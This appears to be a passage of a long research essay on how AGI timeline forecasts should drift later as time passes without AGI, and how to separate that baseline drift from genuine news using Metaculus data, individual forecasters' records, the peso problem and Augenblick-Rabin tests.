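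In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* (2017), Lempert, McGuire and colleagues repeated the task with 120 people, some of whom first held an arm in ice water. The stress made no overall difference. People again waited about 6.5 seconds less when the delays had a heavy tail.

Participants in the heavy-tailed conditions still waited too long. In Lempert and colleagues' version, the best policy was to give up after 2.22 seconds, and only 5 of the 60 participants had an average below that. In the shopping mall experiment, the median participant in the heavy-tailed group earned $7.29 out of a possible $11.25 or so, while the median participant in the uniform group earned $10.69. People adjusted in the right direction in both conditions, but not by enough when the hazard was falling. If AGI forecasters have the same tendency, those whose forecasts imply a falling hazard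 will move their dates too little, and subtracting the full baseline drift will wrongly suggest that they had received good news.

That comparison is loose, partly because how long people wait depends on more than when they expect the reward. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, for example, people gave up sooner after a caloric drink, which has no bearing on when the next reward will come. The participants also had dozens of trials in which to learn the delays, while AGI forecasters have had none.

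### Deadline questions in tournaments

Forecasting tournaments should offer better evidence, because the same people return to the same question for months. If the hazard is constant and nothing relevant happens, a probability P at the opening of a deadline question should fall to

1 − (1 − P)^f

when a fraction f of the time remains. A researcher could collect uneventful questions and compare the actual falls with this formula. Direct tests of this kind are scarce, and most of what exists bears on the matter only indirectly.

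*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares the site's yes-or-no forecasts with two mechanical rules. Both start from how often earlier questions in the same category resolved "yes". One keeps that probability constant, while the other moves it steadily towards 0% if it started below 50% and towards 100% if it started above. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

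| Forecast | Brier score, all questions | Brier score, AI questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rule | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| Moving rule | 0.291 | 0.285 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.127 | 0.210 |

The moving rule made the forecasts worse, but this is weak evidence against adjusting for time because the rule is a poor version of the survival update. It raises every probability that starts above 50%, when an uneventful month should lower it. It also changes forecasts on questions such as elections, where the event has a fixed date and its absence before then is not evidence either way. The crowd beat both rules by much less on AI questions, though this could have many causes besides a failure to adjust.

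Two other patterns are also hard to interpret. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the crowd was less accurate on questions where its forecast moved more, but a hard question would produce both the movement and the error. Forecasters on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, have also tended to overestimate the chance that events will happen. Forgetting to lower forecasts as time passed would produce this bias, but the bias should then be largest towards the end of a question, and it seems to have been larger further from the resolution date.

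The Polymarket prices that Nechepurenko studied come closer to a direct test. On formal regulatory decisions, prices fell by about as much as elapsed time justified, so those traders seem to have adjusted. They had money at stake and an approaching deadline. But Metaculus forecasters receive their scores when a question resolves, which for AGI may be many years after they last thought about the question.

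### Finding out-of-date entries in a crowd

A crowd's forecast can fail to adjust for elapsed time because some members have stopped revisiting their forecasts. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight, but old ones can still count. Metaculus acknowledges in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* that some forecasts "grow stale".

The clearest sign that forecasters haven't adjusted for elapsed time is that they still assign probability to dates that have passed. Metaculus's cumulative chart gives the crowd's probability that AGI will arrive before any chosen date. If it gives q percent for today's date and AGI has not arrived, all of that probability is out of date. The corrected median is at percentile 50 + q/2 of the published curve, by the same rule that gives the baseline drift.

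Suppose everyone in a crowd starts with a constant hazard and a median ten years away. Three years later, AGI has not arrived, half of them have updated for the elapsed time, and half have not returned to the site. If the site averages their curves, the crowd's median is in year 11.6, when it should be in year 13. A reader who expects a three-year shift would wrongly infer that the forecasters had seen evidence moving AGI 1.4 years closer. The old entries each still put 19% of their probability on the three years that have passed, and the updated entries put none there, so the averaged curve puts 9.4% there. Dividing 9.4 by 19 gives the share of out-of-date entries, about half.

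A very small probability on past dates is weak evidence that forecasters have failed to adjust for elapsed time. In July and August 2025, the crowd on Anthony's Metaculus question about weakly general AI still gave 0.1% to dates before March 2020. Metaculus users build their forecasts from smooth curves, whose tails can extend into the past even in a new forecast. By contrast, The Decoder once reported that the crowd's median was January 2026. A forecast that matched the crowd's at that time and was left unchanged would now have more than half of its probability on past dates.

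#### A false alarm

A copy of the Metaculus page saved on 26 October 2026 gives 23 September 2026 as the lower quartile for the arrival of weakly general AI. Taken at face value, this means that over a quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed. Excluding those dates would move the median from September 2027 to about November 2028.

However, a copy of the Metaculus page stored on 26 July has exactly the same figures, including the 682 comments on the question. The October copy therefore repeats the older page. In July the lower quartile was still two months away, so the figures are not evidence of out-of-date entries.

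Comment counts help to put such copies in order. In a copy stored on 20 June, the Metaculus question had 617 comments and a median of 23 June 2028, so the July figures are later, and between the two the crowd moved its median almost ten months earlier. A crowd made up mostly of abandoned entries could not have produced such a large reaction to news.

#### A year of revisions

The older copies allow a test over a longer period.

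| Weakly general AI | July 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower quartile | 28 December 2025 | 11 November 2026 | 10 months later |
| Median | 2 May 2027 | 23 June 2028 | 14 months later |
| Upper quartile | 9 May 2030 | March 2032 | 22 months later |

The July 2025 forecast gave a 34–38% chance that AGI would arrive in the following 11 months, depending on the interpolation method. When those months passed without AGI, the median should have moved 22 to 25 months later, to spring 2029. The crowd's median moved about 60% as far.

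The shortfall might come from good news about AI, out-of-date entries, or a habit of always saying "two years". The median was 1.8 years away in July 2025, and about two years away both in October 2025, when Anthony's question had a median of 17 October 2027, and in June 2026. That is roughly what habit would produce, but habit would also have moved all three quartiles by the same 11 months, and the upper quartile moved by twice that. The forecast widened as it lengthened, as a broad forecast should when the event does not arrive, so most of the crowd's weight was probably on people who were adjusting to some extent. We cannot tell from the quartiles alone how much of the remaining shortfall came from good news and how much from old entries.

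A recent entry does not prove that the forecaster adjusted for elapsed time. When users reaffirm a forecast, Metaculus records a new prediction at the old value. On a question about a date, this gives full weight to a probability curve that doesn't account for the time since the user first drew it.

The crowd's median forecast can also change when nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus gives the example of three users who forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60%, but it falls to 50% if the middle user withdraws. A reader would mistake a revision caused by a change in who is forecasting for drift or news. The number of forecasters on the page doesn't help, because it doesn't show how many have returned recently.

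### A date that moved from 2025 to 2030

Tracking a single forecaster avoids the problem of members leaving a group, but there are usually fewer forecasts to compare. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, expected AGI in roughly ten years when he published an essay on universal learning machines in 2015. By late 2022, he had made a more detailed estimate with a median around 2030. Over those seven years, his forecast date moved about five years later.

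Whether the forecaster lost confidence, as it appears, depends on how his 2015 forecast spread probability across years, which he did not specify. The table assumes that his median was ten years and updates several possible distributions to account for seven years without AGI.

| Shape of the 2015 forecast | Median due in 2022 | Cannell's 2030 by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 2026.6 | 3.4 years later |
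| Rising hazard (Weibull, shape 2) | 2027.2 | 2.8 years later |
| Uniform over 20 years | 2028.5 | 1.5 years later |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 2031 | 1 year earlier |
| Constant hazard | 2032 | 2 years earlier |
| Falling hazard (Laplace's rule) | 2039 | 9 years earlier |

If he had been fairly sure that AGI would arrive in the mid-2020s, his revision reflects bad news beyond the passage of time. If his forecast had a constant hazard, the revision reflects two years of good news, even though he moved the date later. If his forecast was a lognormal with σ of 0.9, elapsed time alone would explain the whole revision. In 2015, that lognormal would have meant a 25% chance of AGI by mid-2020 and a 25% chance of AGI arriving after early 2033, which would not have been an odd thing to believe.

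Cannell then extrapolated his own revisions, which few forecasters do. If AGI still hadn't arrived, he expected to say 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032, with each slip half the size of the one before. His 2029 figure is close to the 2032.6 that a forecaster would calculate in 2022 from a median eight years away and a hazard that rises in proportion to time. So his rule of thumb implied a sensible drift of about 0.36 years per year from 2022 to 2029, though he didn't mention hazard. Readers can later compare his actual 2029 forecast with this one. By his own standard, a forecast of 2031 would mean he had seen evidence that AGI would arrive sooner than he had expected.

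### Rounding and changed definitions

Cannell's figures are round numbers. If he rounded both dates to the nearest five years, each could be off by two and a half years, and the true revision could be anywhere from zero to ten years. That range includes most of the values in the table.

Rounding to whole years causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A forecaster whose median moves 0.2 years later each year, but who publishes only the year, will repeat the same date for four or five years and then move it by a full year. Someone reading one annual revision at a time would see several years of slightly good news and then a sudden disappointment. Rounding can shift each published date by up to half a year, so a revision can be off by up to a year, however long the interval. That error can be much larger than the drift over one year, but over ten years it adds at most 0.1 years per year,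 so it is better to compare forecasts made several years apart. Forecasts rounded to the decade need to be compared over even longer intervals, since a median that moves from 2044 to 2046 may be published as a jump from 2040 to 2050.

Comparing forecasts over a longer interval does not help if the definition of AGI changed between them. Cannell said that his median might be 2034, which would make the revision nine years instead of five, more than a constant hazard explains. In the June 2026 copy, Metaculus' median for the first general AI system was more than four and a half years later than its median for a weakly general one. A writer who quotes one question this year and the other next year will report a change several times larger than a normal year's drift, toward later or earlier dates depending on which question they quoted first.

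A question's definition of AGI can change even when its title doesn't. Metaculus administrators sometimes clarify an open question, especially if its criteria conflict or leave something out. Users who return then forecast the clarified event, while older forecasts still reflect how the people who made them first understood the question. Anyone comparing two crowd medians should therefore check the question's history for clarifications made between the two dates, and start a new series at each clarification that changed what would count as AGI.

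## Measuring how much stronger the evidence from shortening becomes

Once someone has estimated a forecast's baseline drift, they can subtract it from any observed revision to get the news component. If the date should have moved 0.8 years later over the past year but the forecaster moved it one year earlier, the news component is −1.8 years.

One revision is weak evidence because forecasters change their dates for many reasons. A longer record is stronger evidence, and a standard statistical test shows roughly how much stronger.

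### The test

Suppose a forecaster revises a date every January for six years. The revisions average −1.0 year, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. The t statistic measures how far this average lies from the expected one, in units of the average's likely error:

t = (average revision − expected revision) / (standard deviation / √6)

The standard error is 2.0/√6, or 0.82 years. If the expected revision is zero, t is −1.0/0.82 = −1.2, and with six revisions chance alone would produce a t that low or lower about 14% of the time. If the expected revision is a baseline drift of +0.8 years, t is −1.8/0.82 = −2.2, and the probability falls to about 4%.

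The correction matters more for serial shortening, in which every revision moves the date earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of six shortenings in a row would be 1 in 64. With a baseline of +0.8 and the same scatter, each revision has a 34% chance of moving the date earlier, so the chance of six in a row falls to about 1 in 600.

A likelihood ratio expresses the same evidence differently. It is the probability of the observed revisions under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If revisions follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation s, the ratio in favour of an expected revision a over an expected revision b is

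exp( n/(2s²) × [(x − b)² − (x − a)²] )

where n is the number of revisions and x is their average. The rival that fits best is the one that predicts exactly what happened, an average of −1.0. Its likelihood ratio is 2.1 against an expected revision of zero and 11.4 against +0.8. Someone who started with even odds would end at 68% in the first case and 92% in the second. (If the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same six revisions, the ratios are 2.2 and 7.7.)

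The jump from 2.1 to 11.4 overstates how much the correction strengthens the evidence. A rival hypothesis chosen to match the data will always do well, and a hypothesis about AI progress should also allow for elapsed time. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that good news brings the forecast date one year earlier every year. Elapsed time still moves the date 0.8 years later, so this rival predicts yearly revisions of −0.2 years. Both hypotheses now include the same drift from elapsed time, so the correction strengthens the evidence less.

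| Rival hypothesis | Likelihood ratio, ignoring drift | Likelihood ratio, with drift of +0.8 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revisions average −1.0, whatever the drift | 2.1 | 11.4 | 5.4 times |
| News brings the date 1 year earlier each year | 2.1 | 7.0 | 3.3 times |
| News brings the date half a year earlier each year | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 times |

The less good news the rival hypothesis predicts, the smaller the gain.

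### Why the baseline is positive

A consistent forecaster's revisions are expected to average zero only when all futures are counted, including those in which AGI arrives. AGI has not yet arrived, so every recorded series of AGI forecasts lacks the large downward revisions that its arrival would cause. The remaining revisions should therefore average more than zero.

Economists know this as the peso problem. For example, a government might hold its currency at 100 while traders see a 5% chance each month that it will devalue the currency to 60. The traders' best forecast for next month's price is then 98. There is a 54% chance that a year will pass without a devaluation. An economist who studies such a year will find twelve forecasts that were all too low by 2, which makes the traders look stubbornly wrong. But in the one month in twenty when the devaluation comes, the price is 38 below the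 forecast, so the errors cancel on average (0.95 × 2 = 0.05 × 38).

The name comes from Mexico. In *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, Obstfeld (1987) credits the economist Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing the effect, in the prices of peso futures before the devaluation of August 1976. Obstfeld built a model in which a country's money supply may jump permanently in any period, and the jump that traders fear gets smaller the longer it fails to happen. So in each period without a jump, the currency tends to rise a little, although traders had forecast a fall. An economist whose data contain no jump will find that rational traders predicted the wrong direction.

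That small monthly rise is a survival update. Obstfeld asked whether such effects could explain why interest rate gaps, which should have predicted the dollar's movements against four currencies, pointed in the wrong direction on average between 1975 and 1985. He treated the peso problem as one of three leading explanations and reported no consensus among economists.

A reader who compares AGI revisions with zero will likewise mistake a consistent forecaster whose date slips every year for a biased one. But AGI researchers have an advantage over economists, who have to infer the probability that traders gave to a devaluation because nobody recorded it. AGI forecasters often publish enough of their distribution for a reader to estimate the probability they gave to AGI arriving in a period when it didn't.

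### Revisions on record

The size of the correction varies greatly between real series.

| Forecast | Period | Observed revision (years) | Baseline drift (years) | News component (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 to mid-2026 | −39 | +1 to +6 | −40 to −45 |
| Cotra | 2020 to 2022 | −10 | +0.1 to +0.3 | about −10 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | 0 | +1 to +2 | −1 to −2 |
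| Metaculus, general AI | January 2025 to January 2026 | +2.3 | +1.5 to +2.4 | −0.1 to +0.8 |

#### Large revisions

In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 50 years away, or around 2070, according to 80,000 Hours. By mid-2026 it was November 2030. If the 2020 forecast was a lognormal with its upper quartile twice as far away as its median, six years without AGI should have made the median drift about one year later. The drift would be five years if the upper quartile was two and a half times as far away, and six years if the hazard was constant. Measured from these later dates, the 39-year shortening, which is clear even without the correction, becomes between 3% and 15% larger. The true correction is probably nearer the top of that range if the drift is recalculated from each year's new forecast, because the later forecasts gave much more probability to the near future.

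The same is true of the researchers Katja Grace surveyed. 80,000 Hours reports that their median date for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A forecast that was decades away would drift much less than that in a year.

Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to about 2040 in two years, while two uneventful years should have lengthened it by at most a few months. The correction is similarly small for her probability of transformative AI by 2036, which rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. That change multiplies the odds by 3.05. But two uneventful years should have lowered the 15% to about 14.7%, and measured from there, the odds rose by a factor of 3.13.

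Other features of her revision matter far more. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had earlier imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but she now thought automating most AI research would be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the disputed assumptions in her 2020 report held up well even though its central date no longer looks plausible, so a forecaster can be right about how AI will develop and still have to move the date by a decade.

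#### A date that did not move

Kokotajlo's record has the opposite pattern. The AI Futures Project has collected his statements since 2018, and his median for AGI was 2027 in December 2022, November 2023, January and February 2024, and January 2025. A reader who compared the change in his median with zero would conclude that he had learned nothing in two years.

If his 2022 forecast was as broad as the one he published in August 2026, two years without AGI should have moved his median about one year later. With a constant hazard, it should have moved about two years later. Keeping the median at 2027 therefore required news that moved it one to two years earlier. This correction can't be expressed as a percentage of the observed revision, because that revision is zero and the estimated effect of the news comes entirely from the baseline.

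This result is fragile, partly because the AI Futures Project has only a year for most forecasts and uses the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's median could have moved by almost a year in either direction without leaving 2027. He also moved it to 2028 in February 2025, so extending the period by one month raises the observed revision from zero to one year. That is about what the narrower baseline predicts, so the dates would no longer imply any good news. He attributed the change mainly to a new argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, but a forecaster who had failed to account for elapsed time for two years and then corrected for it would have produced the same dates.

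The full test does no better on his record. His January medians, using the project's mid-year convention, give six revisions from 2020 to 2026: −20, −1, −2, 0, 0 and +3.5 years. They average −3.3 years, more than three times as much shortening as in the made-up example. But t is only −0.9 against zero and −1.2 against a baseline of +0.8, because the first revision greatly increases the scatter. Without that revision, the average is close to zero and neither comparison is significant. The first revision is also suspect because his November 2020 statement was about the "point of no return", not AGI itself.

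#### The lengthening of 2025

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, tries to explain why forecasts lengthened during 2025. He reports that the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year, which he calls a 2.5-year extension, though the dates are 28 months apart.

He explains that training models to reason about mathematics and code had not made them good at booking flights or organising events, as people had hoped. Much of the improvement had come from giving models more time to think, and companies could not afford to keep increasing that time at the same rate. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, needed huge amounts of computing power for modest gains. AI was also still changing workplaces much less than demonstrations had suggested.

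Elapsed time alone predicts most of the change. Ånestrand (2025) recorded the Metaculus forecast in early February 2025, with a median in mid-2030 and quartiles at December 2026 and March 2039. The median of a lognormal with that spread should move about 1.5 years later in an uneventful year, and linear interpolation between the quartiles gives 2.3 years. The other copy of the forecast from that month gives 1.7 and 2.4 years. Elapsed time would therefore account for at least three fifths of the 2.3 years that Wiblin set out to explain, and possibly all of it.

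The median at the start of the year is uncertain, however. If it was mid-2030, as Ånestrand found, the forecast lengthened by 3.4 years, and one to two years of that came from bad news. So Wiblin's reasons may have lengthened the crowd's forecast, but probably by less than he thought.

His next account shows how a forecaster can keep the two parts separate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) asked whether each piece of the year's evidence up to July had surprised him. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown much faster. The length of task that AI systems could complete was doubling every four months, but this was no faster than he had expected, so he did not count it. He concluded that his forecast had shortened by about a year. Five months had passed since his previous account, so with a constant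 hazard the news component would be nearly −1.5 years.

Over still shorter periods, the correction is often negligible. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts for AGI about 1.5 years earlier in only three months. Its forecasters had seen little chance that AGI would arrive in those three months, so its absence could hardly move the medians later.

### Where the simple test goes wrong

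Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of elapsed time. The remaining change should average roughly zero if the forecast is a mean date, but for a median the average can be positive or negative even when the forecaster uses evidence perfectly consistently.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that AGI is 5 years away and a 55% chance that it is 50 years away, and will soon find out which. The median is 50 years. It has a 45% chance of dropping to 5 and otherwise stays at 50, so the expected change is a shortening of about 20 years. If the probabilities were reversed, the median would be 5 years and the expected change would be a lengthening of about 20 years. Forecasters with long medians who see a substantial chance that AGI is near should therefore expect their medians to shorten on average, and many AI forecasters in 2020 may have been in roughly that position.

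Using the mean instead creates a different difficulty. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved that any sequence of expected values could come from a consistent forecaster. For example, a mean date could have a 99% chance of moving one year earlier each year and a 1% chance of moving 99 years later. The expected change is zero, but the chance of six shortenings in a row is 94%. Whether such a run is surprising depends on how large a lengthening the forecaster thought possible. Finding that out requires the forecaster's full distribution, because a list of past dates doesn't include it.

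Adding forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they all see the same news. If ten forecasters' revisions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as those of 1.2 independent forecasters. Treating them as ten separate tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

These forecasters also influence each other. In the AI Futures Project's record, Lifland attributes part of his shift from 2050 to 2038 to Cotra's update, and part of a later shift to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. He said he moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Treating Cotra, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt as four independent sources would therefore count some of the same evidence more than once.

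Writers also tend to choose series that have moved. Suppose twenty independent forecasters receive no unusual news, and a journalist writes about the one whose forecast has shortened most convincingly. Each has a 4% chance of producing a t of −2.2 or lower, so there is a 55% chance that at least one will. The choice of starting year has a similar effect. Metaculus forecasts have shortened hugely since 2020, but they lengthened between January 2025 and January 2026.

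### Testing against the forecaster's own model

A researcher can avoid several of these problems by simulating the forecaster. The researcher writes down what the forecaster believed at the start and what evidence they expected to see, generates many possible histories, discards those in which AGI arrives, and calculates the forecaster's revisions in the rest. The researcher can then compare the observed revision with the simulated ones.

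Suppose a forecaster considers AGI equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 10% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1% a year. The forecaster's median arrival date is then 18 years away. Each year the forecaster sees one sign of whether AGI is easy, and the sign is right 70% of the time. This model is simple enough that we can calculate every outcome exactly for six years without AGI.

| Good signs in six years | Chance, given no AGI | Change in the median date |
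| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 49.6% | 47 to 57 years later |
| 3 | 18.5% | 16 years later |
| 4 | 15.7% | 2 years earlier |
| 5 or 6 | 16.2% | about 5 years earlier |

The baseline drift over the six years is 16 years, because three good signs and three bad ones cancel. A forecaster who saw five good signs would have moved the date about 5 years earlier, which makes the news component −21 years. Under the forecaster's own model, a shortening of this size had a one in six chance, so the evidence is weaker than the figure of −21 years suggests. The possible revisions are too lopsided for a bell curve to describe, and subtracting the baseline alone does not make them symmetric.

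Economists use this method on the peso problem. *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies* (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 2001) examines the theory that long-term interest rates reflect the short-term rates that investors expect. US data seemed to refute this theory, but the data might lack the high rates that investors had feared. When five-year rates reached 15.9% in the early 1980s, investors could reasonably have thought short-term rates of 23% possible, but short-term rates never went above 16.3%.

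To estimate what investors might have expected, Bekaert and colleagues pooled data from seven countries, some of which had experienced much higher interest rates than the United States. They then worked out what the usual tests would show in samples as small as the real one. The evidence against the theory became considerably weaker but was still strong enough to reject it. When they also let the extra return on long-term bonds vary slightly, they could no longer reject the model for one-year and three-year bonds, but they could still reject it for five-year bonds.

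AGI has not arrived in any country, so AGI researchers have to take the probabilities from forecasters. The strength of the signs is harder to determine because few forecasters publish how likely they thought each piece of evidence was. A simulation with weaker or stronger signs would give a different answer.

#### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's own test requires no model of the evidence. It uses the movement and uncertainty of a probability, such as the chance of AGI by a fixed deadline. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the current probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

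They illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the coins land heads and then tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. The average movement across the four possible sequences is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

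The rule follows from the martingale property. In any one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2π₀ − 1) × (π₀ − π₁)

where π₀ is the old probability and π₁ the new one. The first factor is known in advance and the second averages zero, so the product averages zero too. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain has too much movement, and someone who glides to certainty has too little.

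This avoids the problem with medians because probabilities, unlike medians, are martingales. It also supplies the missing scale, since a probability must lie between 0% and 100%. And it works when forecasters report at irregular intervals, as most AGI forecasters do.

Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty does not avoid the peso problem. A forecaster who assumes a constant 5% annual hazard gives a 39.3% chance of AGI within ten years, and after one uneventful year gives a 36.2% chance of AGI by the same date. Movement (the squared change in the probability) is 0.001 in that year, while uncertainty (the probability times one minus itself) falls by 0.0076, so movement falls short by 0.0066. If AGI had arrived, movement would have exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 0.129. The shortfall and the excess cancel when weighted by their probabilities, 95.1% and 4.9%. A researcher with data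 only from uneventful years would find too little movement in every year and wrongly conclude that the forecaster reacts too slowly.

Augenblick and Rabin describe almost the same situation with a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe first. If no gaffe comes, the probability of winning rises in tiny steps, and a large enough collection of such steps would lead a careless statistician to reject rational beliefs. As a rule of thumb, they advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3. A question that opens at 39.3% has an expected movement of 0.24 by the time it resolves, so a researcher would need about 13 such questions with independent outcomes, and some of the events would have to happen. AGI deadlines cannot meet these conditions, but questions about AI benchmarks and products can, because many of them have already resolved both ways.

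The test also misses some errors that matter for shortening. It measures whether probabilities tend to return towards 50%, so it cannot detect an error in a move that starts from exactly 50%. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding a steady drift in one direction. For AGI, the simplest such test compares each deadline probability with the value it should have had after an uneventful year, as with Cotra's 35% and 14.7%.

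### What a rejection would show

If a run of shortening survives all of this, it shows that something moved the dates earlier than the forecasters' own models predicted, but not that the new dates are right. AI may have progressed faster than the forecasters expected, or they may have been slow to take in evidence they already had. At first sight, both explanations fit equally well. Either would make the news component negative, so its size alone cannot show which is correct.

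#### Surprising progress

AI predictions whose dates have passed are the best evidence that progress was surprising. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months.

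Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July.

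The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Earlier surveys contain similar forecasting errors. In 2022, AI researchers thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could certainly do so by 2024.

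These results support the first explanation, but they are about benchmarks, revenue and particular tasks. A forecaster could be surprised by all of them and still think AGI depends on something else. Forecasts about the economy were also more accurate, since Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. Progress was also fast during his 18 months, so forecasts that leaned toward fast progress would have looked better than they deserved.

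Whether progress was surprising also depends on who was forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which half expected AI to match humans across the board by 2030. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. People who already expected AGI soon had less reason to shorten their forecasts in 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened theirs.

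#### Slow updating

Some of the record supports the second explanation. Lifland moved his median from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024. He thought this was probably because progress had been faster than expected, and perhaps because he was "further digesting" Cotra's update, which she had published in 2022. He may therefore still have been absorbing it more than a year later. His shift in mid-2024, which he attributed at least partly to the people around him, is hard to connect to any particular event in AI. In 2021 he had deliberately given short forecasts less weight because he thought people who go into AI safety are more likely to hold them.

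Todd's explanation of his own errors also partly fits slow updating. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty. But he also misread how benchmark scores rise, a mistake he could have corrected without new evidence about AI. He had treated an increase from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when on a steady trend it is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

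Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence, in the laboratory and in betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they would have reacted too little to breakthroughs such as GPT-4 and then spent months catching up, while overreacting to minor releases in between.

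Tournament data are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally update too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to produce this, so these forecasters seem to have changed their minds too much. Overreaction also fits the reversals of opinion in 2025 and 2026. Wiblin notes that opinion swung towards pessimism and back while a broad index of AI capabilities kept rising at the steady, faster rate that began in September 2024.

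#### Telling them apart

The timing of revisions is one clue to whether forecasters are updating promptly or slowly. Surprising progress should move a consistent forecaster's forecast soon after it becomes public, and the next news component should be independent of the last. Slow updating should produce a series of shortenings after each large surprise, each predictable from the one before. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts in 2025 do not fit slow updating well. If the crowd had still been catching up, its median should have slipped less than elapsed time implied, but it slipped about that far or further.

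A crowd's movement towards a forecaster is weak evidence that the forecaster is better than the crowd. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% each, while an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and in those cases the crowd moves towards the overconfident forecaster as the outcome becomes clear, so the forecaster seems to have been ahead of it. Any proper scoring rule would still rank the crowd higher, because it would penalise the forecaster more for the tenth event. People who predicted early AGI before that view was common may have seen something that others missed, but others moving towards them does not prove it.

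Lewis proposes checking how well forecasters' probabilities match outcomes over many resolved questions. If their first forecasts are well calibrated and their later ones become steadily more underconfident, they are probably updating too slowly. For AGI, this check would have to use AI milestones whose deadlines have passed.

How to read forecasters' current dates depends on whether they have fully absorbed any surprising progress. If they have, the news component of their next revision is as likely to lengthen the forecast as to shorten it, apart from lopsidedness in how medians move. If they are still catching up, readers should expect further shortening and use a date somewhat earlier than the published one.
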